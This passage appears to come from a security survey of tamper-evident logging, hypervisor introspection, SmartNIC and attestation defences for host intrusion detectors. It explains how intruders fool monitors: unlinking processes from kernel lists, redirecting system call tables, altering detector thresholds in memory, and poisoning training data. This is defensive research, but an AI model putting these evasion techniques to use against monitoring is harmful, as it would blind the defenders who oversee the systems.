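The simplest design sends records to a server that accepts additions but does not let the host change or delete them. Ideally, the host would wait for each record to arrive before allowing the event, but Ahmad and colleagues explain why this is too slow. On their test machine, sending one 512-byte block over a fast USB connection took 90 microseconds. At that speed, a busy server producing 300,000 records a second would need 27 seconds to send one second's worth individually, and networks are often slower still. Sending the same data in one-megabyte blocks raised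 throughput 41 times, so practical systems send records in batches, which are exposed to tampering until they leave the host.

WinSeal keeps the batches small by letting active cores send the records of idle ones. Its typical delay was under 1 millisecond on a busy machine and 3.6 milliseconds on an idle one, and 90% of measurements were below 5 milliseconds. The benchmarks ran 9.5% slower on average than without logging, and eAudit accounted for 8.4 percentage points of that. At the highest load, the programs made an average of 1.27 million system calls a second.

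These figures depend on a reliable network. During an outage, records accumulate on the host and remain exposed until the connection returns, so WinSeal can also tag each record in the kernel. This raises the average slowdown to 15%.

This design also depends on the server's security. Custos argues that log servers run complex software and are an obvious target for an intruder already inside the network, although it reports no documented case of one being compromised. That risk is a good reason to give the server its own administrator account, since an intruder who steals an account shared with the hosts can delete both copies.

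### Custos: protected hardware and peer audits

Custos keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. For each new record, this protected area updates a running hash of the current block of records. It signs the hash only when another machine requests an audit.

Custos is fast because it updates a hash for each event, which takes much less time than signing. Each update took 0.92 microseconds, while an earlier system that also used protected hardware took 0.79 milliseconds per record. The reported rates of 1,086,956 events per second for Custos and 1,266 for the earlier system are one second divided by these times, so they cover only the protection step. The complete logger took 6.61 microseconds per event with Custos, or about 151,000 events per second, and 5.67 microseconds without it. In tests with server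 and scientific software, Custos slowed programs by 1.3% to 6.4% compared with ordinary logging.

The audits detect truncation. At regular intervals, each machine sends a challenge containing a fresh random number to several randomly chosen others. Each recipient must return its latest records within a time limit, signed together with the random number so that it can't reuse an old answer. If an intruder kills the logger, a hardware counter reveals that it did not shut down properly. In a test with 100 machines, each challenging four others every ten seconds, 98.4% of audits came within ten seconds of the previous one, and the longest gap was 28 seconds.

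Each audit also leaves a copy of the records on the machine that requested it, but an intruder who controls enough machines may be able to delete every copy. If half of 100 potential auditors are compromised and Custos requires four copies, the chance that all four go to compromised machines is 5.9%. With ten copies, it is 0.06%. But if one stolen account gives access to every machine, as in the earlier example of hosts under a single administrator, the number of copies makes no difference.

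Custos's developers replayed an attack from a DARPA exercise and added a step in which the intruder erased the logs immediately after gaining full control. Other machines already had copies of all but the last two seconds of records. The copies included the first break-in attempts and the download of a malicious file. The lost records would have shown how the intruder gained administrator rights. The next audit detected the tampering three seconds after the erasure.

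A record in Custos is vulnerable until it reaches the protected hardware, and the paper acknowledges that an intruder might tamper with it first. Custos also can't distinguish a power failure from an attack on the logger, so either may raise an alarm.

### HardLog: a separate device

Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog around a small computer that connects to the host by USB and stores the host's logs. The device accepts new records but deletes old ones only on a signed command from the administrator. The prototype's parts cost $120. The design includes backup power, so an intruder can't destroy records by cutting the device's power.

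HardLog classifies 11 system calls as critical because they are more useful to an attacker. Most of them start programs or change permissions. Before such a call can go ahead, the host must send the device the record of the call and every record still waiting. For 33 other calls, which are more frequent and include those that read files and use the network, the program continues immediately and the records follow within 15 milliseconds.

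The buffer's size sets that limit. Sending a full one-megabyte buffer takes about six milliseconds. A record that arrives just after a transfer begins waits for that transfer and then for its own, which takes about 12 milliseconds in total plus a small fixed delay. With a ten-megabyte buffer, the longest measured delay was 83 milliseconds.

An exploit that takes eight milliseconds could therefore finish before any of its ordinary records are safe. But if the exploit has to start a program or change its permissions to gain control, HardLog saves the whole log before allowing it to do so. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that attackers mostly rely on such critical events.

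HardLog slowed eight common applications by an average of 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for standard Linux logging, but it slowed the database Redis by 48%. When its buffer fills, HardLog pauses any program that tries to do something it must record, rather than dropping records. This protects the log, but it lets an attacker slow the machine by generating events. If the device runs out of space, the paused programs stay paused until the administrator clears the device.

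### Nitro: tags without special hardware

Nitro needs no extra device or special processor feature. It uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, to tag each record as it occurs. Each processor core has its own key and total, so the cores don't wait for each other, and the secrets for a 36-core machine take about 1.2 kilobytes. KennyLoggings stored 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance, a larger target for attacks that leak secrets from memory.

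When Zhao and colleagues deliberately overloaded each system, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its records, depending on the test. QuickLog2, an earlier system that also tags records in the kernel, lost 31% in one test and between 90% and 98% in the other six. A log may therefore be missing most of what happened even if every record in it has a correct tag.

Nitro is fast partly because it leaves records in memory longer. Tagged records can stay in the kernel for more than a second, and then remain on the host until it sends them to another machine. Mishra and Sekar estimate that records are exposed to deletion for about a thousand times as long as in WinSeal. They also criticise Nitro for not tolerating lost records. If overload destroys a record after Nitro has tagged it, the totals no longer match, just as they wouldn't if an intruder had deleted it. WinSeal numbers its records and derives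 each key from the number, so it can still check the records after a gap. However, if an administrator routinely ignores gaps, an intruder has a reason to cause them.

| Design | What has to remain trustworthy after takeover | How long an intruder can destroy a record | Average slowdown | Records lost under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server (WinSeal) | The server | Usually under 5 ms; longer in a network outage | 9.5%, or 15% with tags | No rate reported |
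| Custos | The protected hardware and some of the other machines | Until the next audit, usually within 10 s | 1.3% to 6.4% over ordinary logging | No rate reported |
| HardLog | The audit device | Not at all for critical events; up to 15 ms for others | 6.3% | None; programs wait |
| Nitro | The verifier and its copy of the first keys | Until the host sends the log away, often more than 1 s | About 6% | 0% to 2.2% |

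Researchers measured these slowdowns with different programs and loads, so the table can't show which design is fastest. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 had slowdowns of around 10% in their original tests, but Mishra and Sekar found about 500% or more on busier machines. QuickLog2's original Redis test, for example, generated only about 4,000 events a second.

### An unaltered record can still be false

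All four designs protect a record from the moment the machine commits it, by adding it to a tag or hash or by moving it elsewhere. After that, the intruder either can't alter it or can't do so without detection. The protection doesn't ensure that the record was true when the machine committed it, or that the machine recorded every event.

After an attacker takes over a machine, the kernel that supplies its records can no longer be trusted. The protected hardware in Custos signs whatever the operating system sends it, and the HardLog device stores whatever it receives. According to the Custos paper, no secure logging system can prevent an intruder with full control from choosing which events to log. Ahmad and colleagues disregard every record made after the operating system is compromised. Checking that the logging software is intact and observing the machine from outside each require a separate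 method.

Even an uncompromised machine records only part of what it does. HardLog monitors 44 system calls and Nitro 68, out of more than 300 in Linux. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that recent secure audit systems give investigators too little information because slow logging prevents them from recording many events. Many of 164 published kernel exploits left no trace in the usual logs.

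Some systems also discard records on purpose. A variant of Nitro drops an event if the same process repeated it within the last second, and tags only what remains. This removed 88% of the records in the stress tests and 50% with ordinary applications. An investigator may not need the duplicates, but a learned detector that uses event frequency can. If it was trained on full logs, the shortened ones may look abnormal even though nobody has tampered with them.

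### Before and after the takeover

In the example, a learned detector on the central service can treat records 1 to 999 as the machine's own account. Its detection and false-alarm rates on those records should be close to its rates on an honest log, though it can still miss a disguised attack. From record 1,000 onwards, it catches the attack only by chance, as on the Tuesday night described earlier. Huang and colleagues cite tamper-evident logging to support their assumption that logs are untampered, but it supports that assumption only for the period before the takeover.

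A protected log gives the detector more time. Without protection, the detector has to send an alert before the intruder deletes the record that would trigger it. If a copy of record 990 is stored elsewhere, the central service can score it an hour later, or check it again against a lower threshold after a firewall log raises suspicion. This would help a detector with a strict threshold, such as Orthrus.

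The benefit depends on how many revealing records survive. In the earlier calculation, losing the last five of ten records cut the chance of an alert from 89% to 67%. WinSeal's typical delay on an idle machine is 3.6 milliseconds, so it might lose about five if an exploit produced all ten evenly over eight milliseconds. Losing the last two seconds of records, as in the Custos test, would remove all ten, although the detector may still flag activity from the hours or days before.

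The surviving records also have to reach the detector. HardLog's device relies on the host to forward its records, and a compromised host can stop forwarding them. The records stay safe, but nobody can read them until the administrator recovers the machine. The central service receives nothing in the meantime and should treat missing records as a warning. HardLog was designed for investigations and routine checks, not live detection.

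Correct tags don't show the detector or the verifier where the takeover happened. If it happened at record 1,000, that record passes the same check as record 999, and an analyst who sees a fully verified log may trust a quiet machine more than they should. A failed check doesn't reliably mark the takeover either. The intruder could deliberately spoil the tag on record 1,500 so that the false records from 1,000 to 1,499 appear to belong to the intact part of the log. The analyst needs other evidence to date the takeover, and should treat records from any period of doubt as possibly the intruder's work.

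The same limit applies to training data. Forward integrity can stop an intruder from secretly altering an archive of normal behaviour, or the scores that set a threshold, after the machine has recorded them, but it does not show that the recorded behaviour was normal. In Xiao and colleagues' information-stealing case, even a perfectly protected log would have preserved the intruder's activity as part of the victim's normal history.

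## Can the detector be placed where the intruder cannot reach it?

After a takeover, a protected log preserves whatever the intruder makes the kernel report. To learn what actually happened from then on, a defender needs an observer the intruder does not control. The obvious way to get one is to move the detector off the host, but it then usually records less detail. A network detector, for example, captures little of what happens inside a machine.

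*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026, translated from a 2012 text) gives the traditional requirements for a component that enforces security rules: attackers cannot tamper with it, programs cannot bypass it, and it is small enough for people to check completely. A kernel meets the second requirement, because programs need it for almost everything they do, but it fails the first once an intruder gets inside it. That failure is the main argument for putting the detector underneath the operating system.

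### Watching a machine from below

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system, but the hypervisor keeps control of the real processor and memory. Virtual machine introspection means inspecting a guest's memory and registers from outside the guest. Garfinkel and Rosenblum introduced the idea in 2003 with a prototype called Livewire, which relies on three properties of hypervisors.

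Isolation means that software in a guest virtual machine cannot read or change the hypervisor or another virtual machine, so an intruder who controls the guest's kernel still cannot stop a detector that runs outside it. Inspection means that the hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory, registers and disk. Interposition means that some operations, such as changing a privileged register, hand control to the hypervisor, which can notify the detector and pause the guest before the operation takes effect.

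Suppose Livewire checks whether anyone has altered the guest's remote-login program while it runs. A library works out where the program's code lies in memory, and the hypervisor supplies those pages. The check then hashes each page and compares the result with the hash of a clean copy. Parts of a large program may not be in memory at any given moment, so Livewire checks only the pages that are.

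Three other checks run at intervals. One scans all of memory for fragments of known attack tools, another looks for programs that use a low-level form of network access popular with backdoors, and the third compares the list of processes the guest reports with the list in the guest's memory. The remaining two checks react to events and stop anything from rewriting protected parts of the kernel or switching the network card into a mode that captures other machines' traffic.

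Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire against publicly available attack tools, including several rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The kernel check stopped every kernel backdoor from installing itself, and the network-card check stopped the packet sniffers from working. The memory scan found every tool for which it had a signature, sometimes before the tool had run, because its code passed through memory during the download. Early signatures also raised false alarms. For example, the rootkit name "adore" was too common a string to search for in all of memory.

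The two event-driven checks caused no measurable slowdown while nothing triggered them, because Livewire intercepted only rare events that clearly indicated misuse. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected that monitoring frequent events, such as every system call, could slow the guest considerably. Most learned detectors need a continuous record of such events. Periodic snapshots are a poor substitute because they can easily miss brief attacks, though they are much better at finding a malicious program that stays in memory. If a check examines memory every ten seconds and stealing the password file takes five milliseconds, the check has about a one in 2,000 chance of catching the theft in progress.

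Livewire relies on the hypervisor instead of the guest's kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that this is a good trade because a hypervisor has a simpler interface and far less code, about 30,000 lines in two examples from the time. But they called a compromise of the hypervisor catastrophic, since an intruder who controls it also controls the guests and the detector. An intruder may also get beneath the operating system before the defender does. Hashimoto and colleagues cite SubVirt and Blue Pill, two research projects from 2006 that used a hypervisor to build rootkits the guest could not detect.

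Garfinkel and Rosenblum's rule that all information from the guest is "tainted" also shaped Livewire's construction. The library that interprets guest memory is the part most exposed to malicious data, so it runs as a separate process that can only inspect the guest. An intruder might, for example, turn a list in memory into a loop so that the library never finishes reading it. If the library hangs, Livewire can kill and restart it. Under the rule, false data may defeat a check that depends on them but should not harm the detector in any other way.

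### The semantic gap

A hypervisor reads a guest's memory as numbered pages of bytes, with no labels to identify processes or files. The difficulty of turning those bytes into facts about processes and files is called the semantic gap. *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2007) addresses it with VMwatcher, which uses the guest operating system's own definitions as templates for reading the guest's memory.

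On the Linux systems studied, the kernel keeps a record for each process with the process's number, the location of its memory map and the address of the next record. A published table gives the address of the first record, and VMwatcher follows the addresses from there, reading each record until it returns to the start. Other versions of Linux may arrange the record slightly differently, so a layout template for the wrong version can produce nonsense.

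The method also assumes that the guest's kernel still uses these records in the normal way. Suppose the web server's list links four processes, in the order web server, backup program, intruder's program and logger. An intruder who controls the kernel can change the backup program's record to point straight to the logger. An outside observer who follows the links then counts three processes. The intruder's program keeps running because Linux uses a separate list to choose which process runs next.

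Isolation does nothing to prevent this. The observer is intact and reads every byte correctly, but the intruder has changed what the bytes mean.

### Experiments that fooled introspection

In *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, Srivastava, Singh and Giffin tried this against XenAccess, an open-source introspection library for the Xen hypervisor. They hid a running process by removing it from the kernel's process list, and hid a malicious kernel module (code loaded into the kernel) in the same way. A detector built on XenAccess missed both.

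XenAccess can also monitor changes to the guest's virtual disk. The researchers got around this by putting replacement programs on a temporary disk that existed only in the guest's memory. In another test, they created a file in a monitored folder and deleted it before the kernel wrote the change to disk, so the monitor recorded nothing. They describe all four experiments as evasion, but in the terms used here the experiments are closer to detector compromise, because the researchers tampered with data that the detector trusted.

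Srivastava and colleagues conclude that monitoring systems "require an honest view of the monitored object". They object that introspection is built on the assumption that the guest's kernel may be malicious, yet relies on that kernel's data. They suggest that an introspection tool could still trust the guest's structures if it protected them from attack.

A hypervisor can lock the kernel's code and its system call table, which lists the function that handles each system call, or compare them with a clean copy, because they should not change while the machine runs. Neither method works for the list of processes, which changes whenever a program starts or stops. Attackers can also evade checks on fixed structures. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe attackers who left the original system call table untouched and made the kernel use a different one, so the checker kept examining a table no longer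 in use. Their system, Livewire, tried to prevent this by locking the part of memory that determines which table the kernel uses, but they acknowledged that many other sensitive structures remained unprotected.

### When two views disagree

A rootkit that hides a process must falsify the answers to some queries made inside the guest. If an observer outside the guest gets the true answer, the mismatch reveals the rootkit, even if nobody has seen it before. Livewire's process check used this idea, and VMwatcher extended it to files and kernel modules.

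Jiang and colleagues tested VMwatcher against more than ten Windows rootkits and a dozen for Linux. It detected all of them and identified the hidden processes or files. In one test, the FU rootkit hid a file-transfer program from the Windows Task Manager, but the program appeared in VMwatcher's view from outside the guest. In another, they ran the same antivirus product inside and outside an infected guest. Both scans found one rootkit that was present but not running. Only the outside scan found Hacker Defender, which was running and had hidden its own files, so comparing the scans also showed which rootkit was active.

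Agreement between the two views is weaker evidence. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the standard Linux command for listing processes uses the same list that their attack altered. If VMwatcher reads that list too, both views omit the hidden process and match. VMwatcher may do better on Windows because it searched all of memory there for a byte pattern typical of process records, and a record can remain in memory after an intruder removes it from a list. But the search took 80 seconds for one gigabyte on the hardware of the time, compared with half a second for a Linux guest whose table of addresses was available.

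Innocent differences can also arise when the two views are taken at different moments. On a machine that starts ten short programs a second, views taken half a second apart could differ by about five new processes. Pausing the guest does not fully solve this, because the inside view can only be taken while the guest is running. A simple remedy is to repeat the comparison and report only differences that persist. Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried about such false alarms but encountered none in practice.

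Jiang and colleagues point out two ways to mislead VMwatcher. An intruder can replace the code that schedules processes and keep a private list of hidden processes, although a hash of the kernel's code would expose the change. Malware can also stay in the kernel's cache, the part of memory that holds recently used file contents, and never reach the disk that VMwatcher scans.

### What learned models add

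Srivastava and colleagues built Wizard, a learned detector that monitors the system calls programs make and the guest kernel's requests for hardware, both of which pass through the hypervisor. Wizard does not read the guest's memory. During training, it records which hardware requests normally follow each type of system call.

They demonstrated Wizard on the call that reads keyboard input. In a clean guest, four patterns of hardware requests followed this call, none longer than two requests. They then installed a keylogger, a program that records what a user types, inside the kernel. It wrote each keystroke to a hidden file, which caused additional requests. Eight patterns now followed the call, four of them new, and the longest had five requests. Altering the list of modules would not have hidden the keylogger from Wizard, which ignores the list.

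With Wizard running, copying a large file took 25% longer and compiling a Linux kernel took 16% longer, but converting a video was no slower. The prototype handles events in batches of 50, so it may raise an alarm only after an attack has happened. The researchers expect it to work best on attacks that add file or network operations, and less well on attacks that change only memory or suppress something the kernel would normally do. They tested it against one keylogger and did not measure false alarms.

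With a detector like Wizard, the intruder again has to evade detection. They cannot delete the events but can still try to make them look normal, as in mimicry attacks on ordinary host detectors. On the Tuesday night in the web server example, the intruder might not need to produce any suspicious event until the password file leaves the machine. The file is probably already in the kernel's cache, because the system uses it whenever somebody logs in, and code inside the kernel can read it there without a system call or a disk operation. Sending it out still requires the network, which the hypervisor controls.

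Learned models can also help to close the semantic gap. Handwritten rules for reading memory need updating whenever the operating system changes. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (*Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, 2025) instead trained models to recognise structures in raw memory. They tested mainly on OpenSSH, a common remote login program, then applied what they learned to complete memory snapshots. Their simplest method cuts memory into chunks, and the others add information such as the size of each block and the links between blocks. With this extra information, all their methods reached an F1 score above 80%.

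That accuracy is useful for directing an investigator to the right part of memory, but it is too low for comparing two views automatically. If a model missed 20% of the processes on a machine with 200, and 20% of those it reported did not exist, the outside view would differ from an accurate inside view in about 80 places. These models also learn from memory that an intruder may have written, so mimicry and poisoned training data remain problems.

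Other researchers train models to recognise malware directly in memory snapshots. Fellicious and colleagues describe a public data set of 3,686 malicious samples and 608 harmless ones. A detector that flagged every sample would be right 86% of the time. Because intrusions are far rarer in practice, precision on such data is a poor guide to how many of an analyst's alerts would be real.

### The network and the network card

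A network detector relies only on its own software and the equipment that copies traffic to it, so it keeps working after an attacker takes over the host. Its main weakness, as the earlier comparison with host records showed, is that it can observe little. Garfinkel and Rosenblum add that attackers can shape their traffic so that its effect on the host is hard to infer.

A newer option is to run the detector on the network card. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes a SmartNIC as a network card with its own processing unit. One type, the data processing unit, takes over networking, storage and security work from the machine's main processor. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports that intrusion detection software running on NVIDIA's BlueField card left the host's processor cores almost idle. The survey also lists a statistical anomaly detector that runs on the same type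 of card.

Companies usually move this work to a card to save processing time on the host. The security benefit depends on how they manage the card. If the host's administrator account can change the card's software, an intruder who steals that account can too. If the card is administered separately, it can keep monitoring the host's traffic after an intruder takes over the host.

A card that can also read the host's memory comes closer to a hypervisor's view, and *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that moves introspection onto data processing units. But the semantic gap remains, because the card reads the same bytes that the intruder can alter. The host may also control which parts of its memory the card can reach, in which case a compromised kernel could hide pages from the card without changing the card's software.

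### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

In July 2024, a faulty update to a kernel driver from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Two months later, Microsoft began developing a way for security products to work with less code in the kernel, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). Microsoft announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that the result, the Windows endpoint security platform, was generally available on Windows 11.

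Security products that use the platform run as ordinary programs, outside the kernel. Windows notifies them of activity involving files, processes, the registry (its database of settings) and the Object Manager, the part of the kernel that keeps track of resources such as files and processes. The products can block activity as well as observe it.

Eight companies have announced products that will use it. Bitdefender and Sophos planned theirs for the last quarter of 2026. Products from CrowdStrike and ESET and a preview of Microsoft Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due in the first half of that year. The move away from kernel drivers is only partial. Cimpanu describes products that will rely on them far less, and CrowdStrike's innovation chief spoke of a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection.

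This should make crashes less likely, and it leaves intruders fewer security drivers to misuse. But it does not put the detector out of an intruder's reach, because the product still relies on notifications from the Windows kernel on the same machine. A ransomware affiliate with one of the driver-based tools described earlier could, in principle, falsify or stop those notifications. Products that share one interface may also share its weaknesses, so a technique that blinds one of them could work on several.

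SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reported in August that an administrator can use a legitimate Microsoft driver to tamper with Defender. Nobody had observed this in a real attack, and Microsoft did not consider it urgent to fix because it requires administrator access. That is a reasonable way for a company to prioritize fixes, but an intruder who has taken over a host already has this access.

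When such a product fails, the central service may receive a warning, nothing at all, or records that look normal. Microsoft's *tamper resiliency* documentation lists alerts for possible tampering with Defender's sensor in memory, its settings and its communications. These alerts help if they leave the machine before the intruder finishes tampering.

The table compares these positions once an intruder controls the host's kernel.

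| Position | What it can observe | What it has to trust | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or kernel sensor on the host | Detailed events, including programs and file names | The host's kernel | Silence, or records that look normal |
| Product using the new Windows platform | File, process, registry and Object Manager events | The Windows kernel and the platform | The same, possibly in several products at once |
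| Network detector | Traffic between machines | Its own software and the network equipment | Traffic that passes without inspection |
| Network card with its own processor | One machine's traffic, and on some cards its memory | The card and whoever administers it | Missing pages, or a false picture of memory |
| Hypervisor | Memory, registers, disk and network operations | The hypervisor, and often the guest's data structures | A believable list with entries missing |

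### Guests that the hypervisor cannot read

Introspection gives the operator of the hypervisor complete access to the guest. A company that rents virtual machines from a cloud provider may not want the provider to have that access. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. AMD, Intel and Arm have each designed a version.

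Classic introspection stops working on these machines because the hardware now keeps the observer out. The guest still runs a full operating system with network services, so an intruder can take it over and install a rootkit. The protection against the provider then also shields the intruder from inspection.

AMD processors divide a confidential guest into several privilege levels. An earlier system, 00SEVen, places an introspection agent at the highest level, where the guest's kernel cannot alter it. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture has no such levels inside the guest.

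RealmEye therefore puts the introspection code in the Realm Management Monitor, a small trusted component that already manages Arm's confidential guests and can read their memory. The monitor scans the guest just before letting it resume, so nothing in the guest changes during the scan. It encrypts the result for the guest's owner and passes it to the hypervisor, which can forward the message but not read it.

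A dishonest hypervisor could still help the intruder by warning the rootkit before a scan, giving it time to restore a clean state. To prevent this, RealmEye has a mode in which the monitor chooses the scanning times itself. Every entry into the guest then looks the same to the hypervisor, whether or not it includes a scan. Qu and colleagues note that 00SEVen's requests pass visibly through the hypervisor, though 00SEVen was not designed to defend against this kind of collusion.

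RealmEye was tested against one rootkit, Diamorphine, which hides processes from commands inside the guest by changing two entries in the system call table. RealmEye listed the hidden process and flagged both changed entries, and it raised no false alarms on a clean guest.

| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Reading eight bytes of guest memory | 1,061 cycles |
| Translating one guest address | 4,523 cycles |
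| Encrypting a result | 1,930 cycles |
| Listing 50 processes | 1.16 million cycles |
| Finding and checking the system call table | 192 million cycles |

The time needed to list processes depends almost entirely on the number of addresses to translate. Five translations for each of 50 processes, at 4,523 cycles each, come to 1.13 million cycles, within 3% of the measured figure. On a processor that runs two billion cycles a second, the list would take about 0.6 milliseconds and the table check about a tenth of a second, with the guest paused meanwhile. An outside tool that requests items individually needs at least 0.5 milliseconds per command, so 250 requests would take about an eighth of a second. All these figures come from a simulator that does not model the processor's caches, because no commercial hardware with Arm's design was available. Times on real hardware could differ considerably.

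Qu and colleagues claim that RealmEye gives trustworthy results even when a rootkit fully controls the guest's kernel, but their experiment does not establish this. The process check follows the guest's own linked list of processes, the same kind of structure that Srivastava and colleagues altered to fool XenAccess. Diamorphine, the rootkit in the experiment, leaves that list intact and only filters the output of commands run inside the guest. A rootkit that removed its process from the list would probably escape the check.

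The search for the system call table has a similar weakness. It starts from a processor register that Qu and colleagues say software in the guest cannot forge, but on Arm processors the guest's kernel sets this register. An intruder who controls the kernel could therefore direct the search to a harmless copy of the table. RealmEye's design can also block changes to chosen pages of memory, which would help protect fixed structures as Livewire did.

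Adding this code to the monitor creates a risk, because a flaw in how RealmEye reads a malicious guest's memory could expose the other guests. RealmEye interprets tainted data inside the component that protects every confidential guest on the machine, whereas Livewire did so in a separate process with few permissions.

The guest's owner also needs proof that the monitor sending the results is genuine. This requires remote attestation, a way for a distant machine to prove what software it runs, but the prototype uses a fixed key written into its code. Even with a proper key, a hostile hypervisor can withhold the encrypted results or refuse to run the guest. It cannot forge a clean result, so the owner should treat a missing result as a warning.

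## Can a machine prove that its detector is intact?

The Ivanti checker showed how little a device proves by examining itself. In remote attestation, the machine sends signed evidence of the software it has loaded, and a separate computer, the verifier, decides whether that software is acceptable. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard roles in terms that fit any type of processor. One is the relying party, which acts on the verifier's conclusion. For a learned detector, the relying party could be the central service that decides whether to trust a machine's records.

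### Building the evidence

The evidence has to start from something the intruder can't rewrite. On many computers this hardware root of trust is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a signing key and a set of special registers. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set these registers directly. It can only send the chip a measurement, which is the hash of a file, and the chip then calculates:

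new value = hash(old value, measurement)

When the machine starts, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the chip before running that program. The firmware hashes the boot program, which hashes the kernel, and so on. Nothing checks the code that computes the first hash, so the rest of the evidence depends on that code.

This example replaces the real hash function with a toy one that multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0. In the right-hand columns, an intruder has altered the detector's program file.

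| File | Clean measurement | Register | Measurement after tampering | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot program | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 155 | 927 | 155 | 927 |
| Detector program | 783 | 520 | 096 | 833 |
| Detector's model | 268 | 388 | 268 | 091 |

The verifier expects 388 and receives 091. With the toy function, the intruder could bring the register to 388 by sending one more measurement, 567, because 31 × 91 + 567 = 3,388. With a real hash function, finding such a measurement is infeasible.

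The final value shows that something changed, but not what. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) therefore also keeps a list. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), IMA hashes files when programs run or read them, adds each hash to the list and sends the hash to the TPM. The verifier recalculates the register from the list and finds that the third entry is wrong. If the intruder changes that entry back to 783, the recalculation gives 388, but the TPM still reports 091.

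### Rejecting an old reply

To stop an intruder from reusing an old reply, the verifier starts each check with a new random number, as in the Custos audits. The chip signs this number together with the register's value.

Suppose the verifier sends 7391 on Monday, and the chip signs that number together with its register value, 388. On Tuesday the intruder alters the detector and restarts the machine. The verifier sends 2046, and the intruder answers with Monday's reply. The signature is valid and the register value is correct, but the reply contains 7391 instead of 2046, so the verifier rejects it. Editing the number would invalidate the signature, and the chip will sign 2046 only together with the current register value, 091.

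The intruder can also refuse to answer, but the verifier treats a missing answer as a failed check. *SoK: Integrity, Attestation, and Auditing of Program Execution* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) distinguishes attestation from auditing. Attestation lets a verifier distrust a machine that provides no evidence. Auditing also aims to deliver the evidence when a compromised machine tries to withhold it, so that someone can find out what happened.

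### What happens after loading

IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft internet standard, notes that the random number makes the machine sign again but does not make it measure its software again. A reply of 388 on Tuesday therefore shows that the machine loaded the right files, perhaps weeks earlier.

This load-time evidence can still expose the flawed drivers that many EDR killers use. If the machine measures every driver before loading it, the driver's hash enters the register before the attacker can exploit the driver, and the attacker can't remove the hash afterwards. The verifier would have to reject any driver that the company has not approved, including legitimate ones.

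It does not catch an intruder who changes the detector in memory. Raising the threshold in memory from 5 to 8 would hide the password theft, which scored 6.9, although every file on the disk would still have the right hash. Ammar and colleagues also describe attacks that change no code. The intruder corrupts the addresses that a program uses to move between its own instructions, so that the program runs legitimate pieces of code in a harmful order.

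Rowe's *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) stresses that measurement can detect corruption but not prevent it. An intruder can always act between the check and the moment somebody relies on its result. Repeating the check shortens this gap, provided the component doing the checking is intact.

Control-flow attestation is meant to show what a program did after it was loaded. The verifier sends the machine a random challenge and requests an operation. While the machine performs it, protected code or hardware records the program's jumps, then signs this record together with the challenge and a measurement of the program. The verifier checks whether the program could legitimately have taken that path.

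A basic version would miss the changed threshold. The detector would compare 6.9 with 8 and skip the alert, as it does for every harmless event, so its path would look normal. Some designs also record the data that a program uses, which could expose the change.

These methods are not ready for a typical server. Most of the designs that Ammar and colleagues reviewed were for small embedded devices, many with processors running at 1 to 16 MHz. The designs for ordinary programs either trusted the operating system or put the program in a trusted execution environment. Complete records of a program's path take a lot of storage and bandwidth. If the record is reduced to a single hash, the verifier must work out which of an enormous number of paths produced it.

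Researchers had also neglected the verifier. Ammar and colleagues found no study that had uncovered a complex attack by analysing this evidence remotely. One proposal is to train a neural network on earlier records to recognise bad paths. The verifier would then also be a learned detector and would need its own clean training data.

### Measuring a learned detector

If a machine measures only the detector's program, an intruder can still change the data that determine its verdicts. TPM registers can also hold measurements of these data. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, describe the registers as a record of both the software on a machine and the configuration data it uses.

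| What to measure | Effect of tampering with it | Known-good value |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and audit settings | Events never reach the detector | One for each approved version |
| Agent and feature code | The model receives altered input | One for each approved version |
| Model file | Chosen activity gets a low score | Fixed until the next update |
| Threshold | High scores no longer cause alerts | Fixed only if the threshold is |
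| List of exclusions | The detector skips chosen files or programs | Different in each company |

If the model runs on a central service, that service has to attest to the model and threshold, while the host attests to the rest.

A frozen model is easy to check with a hash, because changing a single weight changes the hash. But Ying and colleagues' detector updates itself while running and calculates a new threshold every 15 minutes, so nobody can list its next correct hash in advance. A company could update the model centrally and publish the hash of each new version, or it could measure the update program and accept whatever model that program produces. The second approach would miss poisoning, because an unaltered update program also learns from false records. Even with a frozen model, a matching hash shows only that the machine has the model the company approved. If an intruder had poisoned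 the training data before approval, the model would still pass.

### An intact detector above a lying kernel

An intruder who has altered the running kernel can defeat a detector even if all of the detector's own parts pass verification. On the Tuesday night in the web server example, the genuine detector applies the genuine model and the correct threshold, but the kernel has left the theft out of the log. Rowe gives a similar example, in which a corrupt kernel hides the malware's folder from a virus scanner that works perfectly. The evidence must therefore cover everything the detector depends on, down to the hardware.

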